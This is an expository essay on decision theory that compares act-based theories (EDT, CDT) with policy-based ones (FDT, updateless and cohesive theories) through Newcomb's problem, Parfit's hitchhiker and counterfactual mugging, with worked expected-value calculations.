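# When decision theory and intuitions about the best policy disagree about what one should do

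## Acts, policies and when the two come apart

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. A formal decision theory is a rule that takes the agent's probabilities and the value she places on each possible outcome, and returns the option that is rational for her. This is usually the option she would have planned to take if she had thought about the choice beforehand. In a small family of problems, the rule and the plan disagree, sometimes by enormous margins, and philosophers have argued for decades about what to conclude from this.

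Parfit's hitchhiker, which goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, is probably the most intuitive of these problems. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) discusses a version in which a woman is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to him. He cannot enforce the deal once they arrive, but he can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once she is safely in the city, paying seems pointless because the driver cannot undo the rescue. But if she can foresee that she will reason this way, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves such people in the desert. Dollars can stand for utility, the numerical measure of how much an agent wants an outcome, with dying as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. If the driver recognises honest promises as reliably as lies,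 a person who would pay has an expected loss of $10,990 (usually the fee, but one time in a hundred her life), compared with $990,000 for a person who would not.

In this story, we can evaluate the hitchhiker's act or her policy. An act is what she does at a single point of choice, given what she knows at the time, such as paying the driver once she is in the city. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every situation she might face. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define a policy as a function from an agent's history, meaning everything she has done and observed so far, to her next action. The hitchhiker's policy is short because she has a decision to make in only one of her possible situations.

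Judging a policy ex ante means judging it from a point before the agent receives the information she has when she acts. Her probabilities at that earlier point are her prior. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, frame the ex ante question as what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier time, which may be hypothetical. The hitchhiker need never have made a plan, as long as there is a fact about which plan would have been best.

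### Two formulas and Newcomb's problem

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the orthodox view is that one should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The two main decision theories disagree about which probabilities to use.

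Write a for an act, x for what the agent has observed, and s for a state, meaning a description of everything that bears on the outcome but that the act does not cause. Let u(a, s) be the utility of doing a when the state is s. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected utility. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells her to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. In symbols, she is to maximise:

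EDT: Σₛ P(s | x, a) · u(a, s)

CDT: Σₛ P(s | x) · u(a, s)

The two formulas differ only in that the evidential one conditions the probability of the state on the act, a. An evidential theorist treats the act she is considering as evidence about the state, while a causal theorist leaves the state's probability unchanged, on the grounds that nothing she does now will affect it. If the act is not evidence about the state, the formulas give the same answer, which is why they agree on most textbook problems.

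Evaluating acts and evaluating policies can give different answers in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent is offered a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before she chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time forecasts her choice. He puts the million in the opaque box if and only if he expects her to take only that box, and then he leaves.

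By the EDT formula, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box. For CDT, let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. The act does not change p, so taking only the opaque box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more. CDT therefore recommends taking both, whatever p is. Philosophers disagree about which choice is right. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one.

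CDT's defenders have reasons for preferring it even though it forgoes the million. Everitt and colleagues also describe a world in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but it is evidence that one has the parasite, so on the simplest reading of the EDT formula one should not pet it. That conclusion seems silly, and the causal formula avoids it. Problems in which the agent's choice is evidence about something it does not cause are called Newcomblike.

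Judged in advance, the policy of taking one box looks far better than the policy of taking two, and even a follower of CDT can agree if someone asks her early enough. In a variant from Everitt and colleagues, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she later takes both boxes. A CDT follower signs if she can do so before the predictor makes his forecast, because signing then causes him to fill the box. After the forecast, the contract is worthless to her.

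So CDT's ex ante verdict depends on when the agent plans and how the predictor works. In an extreme case from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor bases his forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, and CDT recommends taking both boxes no matter when in her life she plans. They therefore measure a policy evidentially, by how much utility to expect given that the agent has it. The policy values for the next problem use the same measure.

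### The same problem with the boxes open

Choosing between EDT and CDT does not remove the conflict with the best policy, because neither theory follows that policy in a slightly changed version of Newcomb's problem. In this version, the agent can look inside the opaque box before she chooses. Everitt and colleagues point out that a follower of EDT will avoid looking, because she knows that she would take both boxes once she saw the contents, and this is evidence that she would find the opaque box empty.

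In Gary Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem, both boxes are open, so she can't avoid seeing what they hold. The small one holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large one if and only if he expected her to leave the small one behind on seeing the large one full. He is again right 99% of the time.

The large box can be full or empty, and in either case the agent can take the small box or leave it, so she has four possible policies.

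| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| leave the small box | take the small box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| leave the small box | leave the small box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| take both | take the small box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| take both | leave the small box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 |

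The best policy is to leave the $1,000 when the large box is full and to take it otherwise. It beats the policy of always taking everything by $979,010. With these stakes, leaving the $1,000 when the large box is full is part of the best policy as long as the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

When the agent sees that the box is full, the probability that it contains the million is 1, whichever act she considers. Both formulas therefore give $1,001,000 for taking both boxes and $1,000,000 for leaving the small one. EDT and CDT differed in Newcomb's problem because the agent's act was evidence about what the box contained. Here it provides no further evidence, so both theories recommend taking both boxes, even though that act belongs to a policy worth about a ninetieth as much as the best one. Yudkowsky and Soares report that most people who consider the case also think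 it rational to take both, though people who predictably do so hardly ever see a full box.

Transparent Newcomb is the hitchhiker's problem with $1,000 added to every payoff, assuming that the agent takes the small box when the large one is empty. The hitchhiker's payoffs are $1,000,000 for a free rescue, $999,000 for a rescue she pays for, and nothing for being left behind. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore find it odd that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suspect that the framing explains the difference, particularly the moral overtones of cheating a man who has just saved one's life. Their own functional decision theory (FDT) recommends leaving the small box, as do the updateless theories, which choose a policy using the prior and then follow it.

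### Why best policy and best act usually agree

Suppose a fair coin, instead of a predictor, determines whether the large box is full. Leaving the small box when the large one is full, and taking it otherwise, now has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500,500. Always taking everything has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000. The best policy is now to always take everything, which includes the act that both formulas recommend when the large box is full. The $500 difference is the extra $1,000 the agent gets by taking the small box when the large one is full, times the 0.5 probability that it is full.

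That holds quite generally. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, call a way of choosing dynamically consistent if the agent, after seeing the data, still finds it optimal to do what the ex ante best rule prescribes. It is a standard result that an agent who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' theorem is dynamically consistent, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let π be a policy and π(x) the act it assigns to observation x. Its ex ante value is

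V(π) = Σₓ P(x) · Σₛ P(s | x) · u(π(x), s)

The inner sum is the expected utility of the act π(x), calculated with the probabilities the agent will have after seeing x. The outer sum averages this over everything she might see. Suppose π is the best policy, but for some x with positive probability, another act b has higher expected utility than π(x) by those updated probabilities. Then consider a new policy that assigns b to x and otherwise matches π. The term for x is larger and the other terms are unchanged, so the new policy has a higher ex ante value than π. This contradicts the assumption that π is the best policy, so no such b exists.

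This argument covers one observation followed by one act. For a longer sequence, one works backwards from the last choice, where the argument applies unchanged. The expected utility of choosing well there becomes part of the payoff of the choice before it, and so on back to the start. The result does not cover situations that had probability zero in advance, since a policy can assign any act to those without losing ex ante value.

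The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Peter Hammond with showing that only an agent who maximises expected utility and updates in the Bayesian way can plan to follow any path through a sequence of choices that she judges optimal at the outset. Any other agent will, in some sequence, foresee herself abandoning the best plan. Many theorists count this as a strong argument for expected utility, and it helps explain why the exceptions are so awkward. Followers of EDT and CDT maximise expected utility and update in this way, yet they still depart from the best policy at the full box.

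### How the agreement fails

The proof requires a policy's value to be a sum over observations, so that one can improve the policy piece by piece. The weights in that sum must be the agent's own updated probabilities. She must have perfect recall, meaning that she never forgets what she has seen or done. The swap must also leave all the other terms unchanged, which requires that neither the probabilities nor the payoffs depend on the policy itself.

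A predictor violates the last of these requirements. In transparent Newcomb, changing the best policy to "take both" at the full box gains the agent $1,000 there, as in the proof, but it also lowers her probability of seeing a full box from 0.99 to 0.01. The formula should therefore use P(x | π) instead of P(x), and with that change the argument is no longer valid.

Acts and policies can also diverge without a predictor, when two agents reason alike. Yudkowsky and Soares describe psychological twins in separate rooms who reason in the same way and know it. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Neither can influence the other, so under CDT each should defect to gain an extra $1,000 whatever the other does. But the twins share the same policy, and cooperating as a policy earns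 each of them a thousand times as much as defecting.

Cooper and colleagues treat predictors and twins alike, as parts of the environment whose behaviour is a function of the agent's own policy. This dependence can be quite loose. In ordinary Newcomb with a predictor who is right three times out of four, they calculate that one-boxing is still worth $750,000 ex ante, against $251,000 for two-boxing. Everitt and colleagues argue that such cases also arise outside thought experiments, as when spouses judge whether a partner will be faithful or employers judge whether an applicant is trustworthy. Such people often judge better than chance, which is enough for the same reasoning to apply if the stakes are high enough.

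The proof also fails, at a different step, when an agent forgets. If she cannot tell a later choice from an earlier one, her policy has a single entry for both, so swapping that entry changes two acts at once. She may also be unsure which choice she is facing.

Attitudes to risk can cause a conflict even in cases with no predictor, copy or memory loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais that uses a lottery of 100 numbered tickets. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. But when both options are changed so that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing, many of the same people prefer the gamble. No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences, because the change affects the two options equally.

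Suppose such a person chooses only after hearing that her ticket is among the first 34. In both versions she faces the same options, $2,400 for certain or $2,500 unless she holds ticket 1. If she considers only what can still happen, she must choose the same way in both versions, so in one of them she departs from the plan she preferred beforehand. The proof fails for her because the value she puts on a plan is not a sum of separate pieces. How much the risk of ticket 1 bothers her depends on what the other tickets would have paid. Some defenders of these preferences reply that she should be resolute and stick to her plan. The encyclopedia entry questions this reply on the grounds that it is hard to see what choosing against one's own present preferences could mean.

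Statisticians face a similar problem in practice. The minimax regret criterion uses no prior and picks the rule with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best one could have done. When Lim and Park applied a rule of this kind to real experimental data, it sometimes prescribed a treatment for groups in which the treatment's estimated effect was negative. Here the ex ante optimal rule looks absurd at the moment of action, and they take that as a reason to look for a different ex ante criterion.

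The best act and the best policy can also conflict because the agent's aims change, which the proof assumes they don't. This kind of conflict is less puzzling. Ulysses wants to get home to Ithaca, but he knows that the sirens' song will make him want to stay on their island, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast. His earlier and later selves favour different acts because they have different aims. The hitchhiker, however, wants to live and to keep her money both in the desert and in the city. The agent at the full box likewise wants as much money as she can get, both before and after the forecast, and she has made no mistake in her calculations. Yet EDT and CDT both recommend an act to her that belongs to a policy almost anyone would have rejected in advance. This raises the question of whether to follow the formal theory or the intuition about the best policy when they disagree.

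## The view that the formal theory is right about acts and the intuition is about something else

One answer is that the theory and the intuition do not conflict. A theorist who recommends taking both boxes when the box is full is making a claim about an act, while someone who thinks it far better to be a person who leaves the small box is talking about a policy, or about the character that leads people to follow it. Both claims can be true if the best policy or character can sometimes produce an irrational act.

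### Making oneself irrational

Derek Parfit gives the best-known argument that it can. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes a man whose house a robber has broken into. The police are coming but are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he gets the gold in the man's safe within five minutes. Handing over the gold is dangerous because the family could give the police the number of the robber's car, so he may well kill them all before he drives off. Ignoring the threat is also dangerous, because he may kill one child to show that he means it.

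The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks it, reels about the room, and tells the robber that he loves his children and therefore wants them killed. Threats and torture no longer work on him. The robber gains nothing by staying, and he has less reason to kill a man who seems unlikely to write down the getaway car's number.

Taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory. What the man does under its influence is irrational, even though a rational decision led to it. Parfit generalizes from this case to the self-interest theory, on which the rational act is whatever is best for oneself. Some people's lives would go worse if they never did what they believed to be worse for them. This makes the theory what he calls "indirectly self-defeating", but it doesn't show that the theory fails on its own terms, because the theory doesn't require people to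 be incapable of acting irrationally.

The philosopher David Gauthier drew the opposite conclusion from a case much like the hitchhiker's. People cannot always conceal their intentions when they negotiate, so those who really are trustworthy get agreements that others miss. Gauthier argued that because it is in our interests to be trustworthy, it is rational to act on that disposition, even when we know that keeping a particular promise will be worse for us. In *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality* (2001), Parfit replies that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. He thinks Gauthier's view sounds plausible largely because the example is trustworthiness.

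Suppose two people share a desert island, and one of them has a bomb and a habit of carrying out his threats. The other makes himself into someone who ignores threats, and lets the first man see this, so that threatening him becomes pointless. Through some lapse, the first man still threatens to kill them both unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's view, it is rational to keep the coconut and be blown up, because ignoring threats was the best disposition to have. Parfit takes this as a reason to reject the view.

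He also points out that different dispositions can be in our interests at different times. While the hitchhiker is in the desert, she benefits from being disposed to pay, but she would benefit from losing that disposition once she reaches the city. Anyone who judges her act by the disposition behind it has to say which of those times counts, and why.

### One standard for many things

Parfit's argument shows that a good disposition can lead to irrational acts. The moral philosopher William MacAskill offers a general framework for such cases in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He calls anything that a theory evaluates an evaluative focal point. Theories usually evaluate acts, but they can also evaluate characters, motives, beliefs or sets of rules.

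A theory may evaluate some things directly and others only indirectly. MacAskill's example is the rule-consequentialism of the moral philosopher Brad Hooker, which judges sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best set. On that view, the right act need not have the best consequences. In decision theory, CDT and EDT evaluate acts directly, while an updateless theory evaluates policies directly and acts by whether they fit the best policy. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear what FDT is supposed to evaluate, since they write sometimes about acts and sometimes about the agents who follow a theory.

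MacAskill also separates a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. The criterion of success in chess is checkmate, but a player who thought about nothing else would lose, so good players rely on rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Likewise, a utilitarian holds that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but may do more good by following rules like "almost never lie" than by working out the consequences each time. On his reading, CDT and EDT are criteria for acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly looking for the best procedure for an agent to follow, so it would be odd to treat their theory as a rival to the other two. He adds that the best procedure will not look much like any of the three theories, because no human brain could carry out their calculations from moment to moment.

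He proposes *global* expected utility theory, which says that for any kind of thing we evaluate, such as acts or character, the right option is the one that maximises expected utility. He prefers the causal version, and applies it to the prisoner's dilemma, the game that Yudkowsky and Soares's psychological twins are playing. Defecting is the right act if the agent has no charitable reason to want the other player to have the money. But a cooperator is the right sort of person to be if the agent will face such games repeatedly, if her past conduct affects whom she gets to play with, or if other people can see what sort of person she is.

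Suppose strangers play the twins' game with the same payoffs. Other players read an agent's character correctly with probability q, cooperate with anyone they take for a cooperator, and defect against everyone else. A cooperator then expects q × $1,000,000, while a defector expects q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,001,000. Being a cooperator is better if q is above about 50.05%. At 90%, a cooperator expects $900,000 and a defector $101,000. Yet in each game, defecting pays $1,000 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

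Both results come from the causal formula. They differ because a person's character affects how other people behave, while an act that nobody sees until the game is over does not. This explains fairly well why the best act and the best policy conflict in the cases where they do. In transparent Newcomb, an agent's policy affects whether she finds the large box full, but once she sees that it is full, taking the small box as well does not change what the large one contains.

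MacAskill thinks the same treatment works for blackmail and the hitchhiker. He dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" because it suggests that a single thing is both rational and irrational. In his view, the act is irrational, but it results from a disposition it is rational to have.

Other two-boxers concede at least as much. According to *Why one-box?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, they can agree that the best type of agent takes one box, and even that the rational theory to follow from now on is one that takes one box whenever the predictor has not yet made his forecast. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, accepts in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that one-boxers end up richer in the transparent case, but still considers it rational to take both boxes.

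The causal version doesn't cover every case, though. If twins play once, in separate rooms, with nobody watching, neither gains by becoming a cooperator, since a change in one twin's character doesn't cause a change in the other's. An agent also can't gain by becoming a one-boxer if the predictor made his forecast from her DNA at birth, as in the case from Cooper and colleagues. In both cases global CDT rejects the policy as well as the act. A defender who wants to say that the intuition is right about policies must then either evaluate policies evidentially, as Cooper and colleagues do, or admit that the intuition is sometimes wrong about policies too. MacAskill can admit this, because his claim about cooperators is conditional.

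### Separate theories for separate questions

MacAskill applies one standard to many things. The researcher Cole Wyeth instead divides the subject into three theories, ordered by how many simplifying assumptions they make.

At the top is action theory, which treats the decision-maker as separate from the rest of the world and addresses which act is best. Wyeth places CDT here. Policy theory allows that details of an agent's policy may affect her surroundings by some route other than her acts, as when a predictor simulates her. FDT belongs here, and so does EDT on some readings. Agent theory, at the bottom, treats the agent as a physical part of the world, whose brain or hardware has limits and can break. Its question is what would be the best thing to build, which might not be an intelligent agent at all but, if the world is about to flood, a boat.

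Wyeth applies this division to Newcomb's problem, and thinks that someone designing an agent for a world full of Newcomb's predictors should make it take one box. Wyeth would also take one box in person, but only because there seems to be a 50% chance of being the predictor's simulation. Without that chance, Wyeth would take both.

Wyeth's ladder supports the formal theory less strongly than MacAskill's framework does. MacAskill holds that the causal verdict on an act is correct, whereas Wyeth treats action theory as an approximation that works well when policies don't leak. The agent faces the full box because her policy did leak. Wyeth also thinks that agent theory should ultimately decide whether CDT or EDT is better, but nobody has worked out that theory yet.

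A proposal from July 2026 moves updateless reasoning out of decision theory and into a separate subject called *commitment theory*. It starts with a blackmailer who is nearly perfect at predicting people. He threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless the agent pays him $100. Making a threat is slightly inconvenient for him, so he threatens only people he expects to pay. Everyone agrees that if the agent can bind herself in advance not to pay, she should. There are many situations like this, and she can't list them all. So she should make one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to. Commitment theory is the study of what that commitment covers.

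The recommendations match those of FDT, but nobody has to call the recommended acts rational. A hitchhiker who has made the commitment can believe at the cash machine that paying is irrational and still pay, out of something like loyalty to her earlier self. People do this on a smaller scale when they resolve in the evening to get up early and then do so without wanting to. The proposal's author grants that it is an empirical question whether the resolve would survive when the agent's life is at stake. The author ultimately prefers a different account of these problems, and offers this one mainly to make the recommendations easier to accept.

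The proposal also separates two disputes that people often conflate. The first, between EDT and CDT, is about how to work out what depends on a choice. The second, between updateless and updateful theories, is about whether to make that calculation from the prior or from what the agent now knows. On this account only the second concerns commitment, so a person could combine the general commitment with either EDT or CDT.

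### The dispute of summer 2026

The commitment proposal was partly an attempt to end an argument that began nine days earlier, when the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). The post argues that FDT has no definite content and recommends absurd acts wherever its content does seem clear.

The complaint about content concerns FDT's instruction that an agent consider what would happen if her decision function had a different output. A function's output is a mathematical fact, so a different output is mathematically impossible, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact about what other functions would do in that case. If the predictor runs a rough model of her instead of an exact copy, nothing determines whether the model's output changes along with hers. She could use correlation instead, and ask what she would expect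 of the predictor if she learned that her function's output was "one box". But that turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT and brings back the kind of advice that put people off EDT, such as not petting the kitten.

The essay also borrows MacAskill's example of two calculators that are identical except that one shows a minus sign exactly when the other doesn't. Whether they are running the same algorithm seems to depend on what the minus sign means to their users, and FDT needs there to be an answer.

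The essay gives two examples of absurd acts that FDT recommends. In MacAskill's Bomb case, FDT recommends burning to death over paying $100. In the case the essay adds, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates each sleeper and wakes only those he expects to cut off a leg, painfully and for no benefit, thirty years after waking. He is right 99.9% of the time. FDT recommends cutting off the leg when the time comes, because people with that policy are far more likely to wake up. Bentham's Bulldog replies that by then the agent's chance of being awake is already 100%.

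Formally, this case is very close to Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of the $1,000. The main differences are the thirty years and that nobody gains from the leg, whereas the driver has earned his money. If someone would pay the driver but keep the leg, gratitude or fairness may explain much of her intuition about the driver, and that intuition would give less support to the idea that the best policy makes the acts it requires rational. Not everyone has both intuitions. One reader answered that cutting off the leg is correct, but doubted that they would have the courage.

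The essay also distinguishes good dispositions from rational acts. Suppose a predictor blackmails only those who would pay him $100 to avoid having their lives ruined. Critics of FDT agree that it is better to be disposed not to pay, but they hold that someone already facing the threat should pay, because $100 is a small price for not having one's life ruined. A defender of FDT who argues from the benefits of refusing therefore assumes the point in dispute, which is whether it is rational to act on beneficial dispositions. According to the essay, decision theories are theories of rational choice, not of how to program an AI.

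The longest reply, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), appeared four days later. It concedes that Yudkowsky and Soares left FDT underspecified and offers a version that avoids impossible worlds. The agent begins with the act that CDT recommends. She then looks for processes in the world that compute the same function as her decision process once one relabels the inputs and outputs. The two calculators pass this test, since adding or removing a minus sign turns one into the other. If she finds such a process, she asks whether she could do better by choosing as though she set its output along with her own, and she discounts the gain by the chance that the match is not real. If she finds nothing she can use, she does what CDT recommends. She takes one box if the predictor simulates her and both if the predictor merely checks her for a gene. The drawback is that two agents in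 the same situation may get different advice because one of them is better at finding matches.

The same reply addresses absurd acts by comparing the predictor to a criminal who encrypts a company's data and demands a ransom. He loses money when he attacks a company that refuses to pay, so he tries to pick companies that will give in. He almost never attacks companies with a policy of refusing, but occasionally he misjudges one, and it loses its data. Its refusal looks foolish if one considers only that attack, but in games like this a player often accepts a loss in one branch for gains in the others. The reply concludes that critics are judging the branch while defenders are judging the policy, and the word "rational" doesn't settle which of them is correct.

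Other readers objected to the test itself. One argued that it is unfair to judge a theory by a case that arises once in a trillion trillion times, since any gamble looks bad if judged only by the times it fails. Bentham's Bulldog answered that a theory of rational action has to give the right verdict in every case, however rare, just as a single wrong verdict would refute utilitarianism. That seems right, but it will persuade only those who already agree that the verdict in the rare case is wrong. Another reader complained that the essay settles the dispute by definition when it says that decision theory is about acts and not dispositions.

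Even if the complaint about content succeeds, the original conflict remains. The ex ante values of the four policies in transparent Newcomb follow from the predictor's accuracy and the payoffs, so calculating them doesn't require a theory of impossible worlds. Abram Demski, a researcher who defends updateless theories, made much the same point in a comment on MacAskill's critique, arguing that an updateless agent gets the highest expected utility by her own prior, at least in single-player problems without uncertainty about logic.

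### Two verdicts and one act

An agent who accepts this view believes that taking both boxes is the rational act, but that someone with the best character would leave the small one. She still has to choose, and one reader of the June essay described this as a dilemma. If she acts on her belief about which act is rational, the predictor will foresee it, and she will hardly ever see a full box. If she doesn't, then the ideal agent ignores what she herself considers rational.

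A defender of the view accepted the second option. The ideal agent takes one box, even though the ideal act is to take both. This is not a contradiction, and ethics has similar cases. Parfit describes a mother who gives her own child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. A consequentialist can say that she acted wrongly, but that it would also be wrong for her to lose the love that made her do it.

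MacAskill's comparison with chess is less helpful here. A chess player follows rules of thumb because she can't calculate all the way to checkmate, and if she could, she would drop the rules and win. The agent at the full box already knows that the causal criterion favours taking both boxes, yet having the best character would still lead her to leave $1,000 behind. Parfit's robber case leaves out this difficulty because the man has taken a drug that stops him from thinking clearly about what to do, whereas the hitchhiker has to pay while thinking clearly.

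So the view depends on agents having some way to make themselves act against their own considered judgement. People often have one, through habit, shame or affection. When a reader asked whether Bentham's Bulldog would pay at the cash machine, Bentham's Bulldog replied that it would depend on empirical facts about the author's psychology. This is consistent, but it means that the hitchhiker gets conflicting advice from the theory, which implies that in the desert she should become someone who will pay, and that in the city she should not pay.

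Demski thinks that good advice cannot work like this. He sees an agent as a collection of decisions that share a purpose, as the parts of an animal do. Advice should serve the agent's purposes, so it should not set one of the agent's decisions against another. He suggests a possible test, on which decisions conflict if some other way of deciding would be better from the standpoint of at least one of the agent's decision points and worse from none.

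Everitt and colleagues describe a contract that fines the agent for taking both boxes, which shows how such conflict can cost an agent money. A follower of CDT wants money both before and after the forecast, yet she spends $300,000 to keep herself from taking both boxes. An agent who would have taken one box anyway keeps that money.

Defenders can reply that this shows only how useful it is to be a one-boxer, which they have never denied. If the agent could change her character for free, global CDT would recommend that instead of the contract. They can also say that when she takes both boxes after seeing that the box is full, no earlier or later stage of her life is worse off. The policy does badly if the predictor left the box empty, and she can see that he didn't. Her decisions conflict here only if she cares about possibilities that she has already ruled out. Demski partly grants this.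 His sketch, which he says is unfinished, allows for an agent who cares only about the world she turns out to be in, and such an agent can follow updateful advice without working against herself. His argument is therefore strongest when one actual stage of a life has to pay to restrain another, as with the contract.

The commitment proposal raises a different objection, about cases nobody anticipated. In counterfactual mugging, a stranger tells the agent that a coin landed tails and asks her for money. He says that if it had landed heads, he would have rewarded her, provided he had predicted that she would pay on tails. Suppose the result was already determined, so that heads could never have come up. Once the agent knows this, she gives heads no weight, whether she is evaluating an act, a character or a set of rules. Unless she already had a disposition to pay, global evaluation will not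 recommend one now. The commitment proposal instead has her work out, in each new situation, what it would have been right to commit to before she learned the relevant facts.

A global theorist can respond that the general commitment is itself a disposition, which her theory also evaluates. An agent who considers the commitment early enough will see that she would benefit from it, and once she has adopted it, it covers cases she never thought of. The proposal recommends it on just these grounds. This response does not cover an agent who never made the commitment, or who came to it only after the coin had landed. The global theorist can agree that it would have been good for this agent to be bound, but will add that she is not, much as someone who never made a promise has none to keep. Anyone who thinks the agent should pay even so is no longer talking only about policies or characters, and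 must hold that the best policy also determines which act is right.

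## The view that the best policy settles what one should do

When the hitchhiker reaches the city, she is in exactly the situation she planned for. She judged in the desert that it was best to be someone who pays, knowing that she would already be safe when the time came to pay. A theory that implies she should now keep the money implies that she should do something she considered with a clear head and ruled out. Defenders of policy-based theories conclude that such a theory is wrong about the act, even if its proponents concede that she would benefit from being someone who pays.

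Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, with enough warning, followers of either EDT or CDT would commit themselves to leaving the $1,000 behind in transparent Newcomb. They argue that if it is rational to commit oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had done so.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) add in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent loses nothing by choosing among policies. One of her options is to respond to each observation as an updating agent would, and if another policy is better, she can follow that one instead, which the updating agent cannot do. This is correct if one evaluates policies by the prior, so the dispute is largely about whether an agent should still evaluate them that way after learning more.

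### Keeping to a plan

Some versions of the view rely on plans the agent has actually made. Soares and Fallenstein credit David Gauthier's article "Assure and Threaten" (1994) with the proposal that agents should decide by choosing a whole policy. Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends resolute choice, in which an agent makes a plan and carries it out even when she would choose differently if starting afresh. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) groups Gauthier's and McClennen's views together as theories on which an earlier plan or commitment can oblige the agent later.

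Meacham discusses a case by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne that shows what a plan can achieve. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve one by one, at ever shorter intervals, finishing after two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, and expulsion is worth −10 to her.

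No single piece makes the difference between Eve taking finitely many pieces and taking infinitely many. So if she regards her choices as independent of one another, she should take every piece according to both EDT and CDT. She then ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, although stopping after 100 pieces would have given her almost 1. The case involves no predictor. The usual proof that the best policy consists of the best acts doesn't apply here, because it works backwards from the last choice and Eve has no last choice.

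If Eve planned to stop after 100 pieces and is resolute, she must refuse the next one. To do this, she needs to have made the plan beforehand and have the willpower to turn down a piece that would do her no harm by itself. Resolute choice doesn't help someone who made no plan because she didn't foresee the problem.

### Cohesive decision theory and counterfactual mugging

Meacham proposes a rule, cohesive decision theory, that requires neither plans nor willpower. The agent is to do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do, whether or not she ever thought about it. Meacham calls a policy that covers every decision problem an agent could face a comprehensive strategy. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy S is

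CoEU(S) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : S) · iu(wᵢ)

Here each wᵢ is a way the world might be, ic stands for the agent's initial probabilities, and iu for her initial utilities. The colon can be read evidentially, so that ic(wᵢ : S) is the initial probability of wᵢ given that she follows S, or causally, so that it is the initial probability that wᵢ would come about if she followed S. The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and does what it assigns to her present situation.

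The hardest test of such a rule is counterfactual mugging, which Nesov (2009) introduced on LessWrong. After a fair coin lands tails, a perfectly honest predictor asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, provided he had predicted that she would pay on tails. She learns of the arrangement only after the toss, so she couldn't have signed a contract that would penalise her for refusing. Nesov also stipulates that the offer will never recur, and that the coin landed tails in practically every branch of the quantum multiverse, so she can't assume that another version of her is collecting the prize.

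We can apply the formula on its evidential reading by comparing two strategies that differ only in what the agent does when the predictor asks for the money, so that the rest of her life does not affect the comparison.

| Outcome | Utility | Initial probability if she would pay | Initial probability if she would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, and she receives the prize | 10,000 | 1/2 | 0 |
| heads, and she receives nothing | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
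| tails, and she hands over $100 | −100 | 1/2 | 0 |
| tails, and she keeps her money | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The strategy of paying is worth 1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100 = $4,950, and the strategy of refusing is worth $0. The better strategy assigns "pay" to her situation, so she pays. EDT and CDT use her current probabilities, on which heads has probability zero, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. Paying can be the better strategy even if the predictor is imperfect. If he is right with probability q whatever her strategy, paying is worth 5,000q − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q is above 50.5%.

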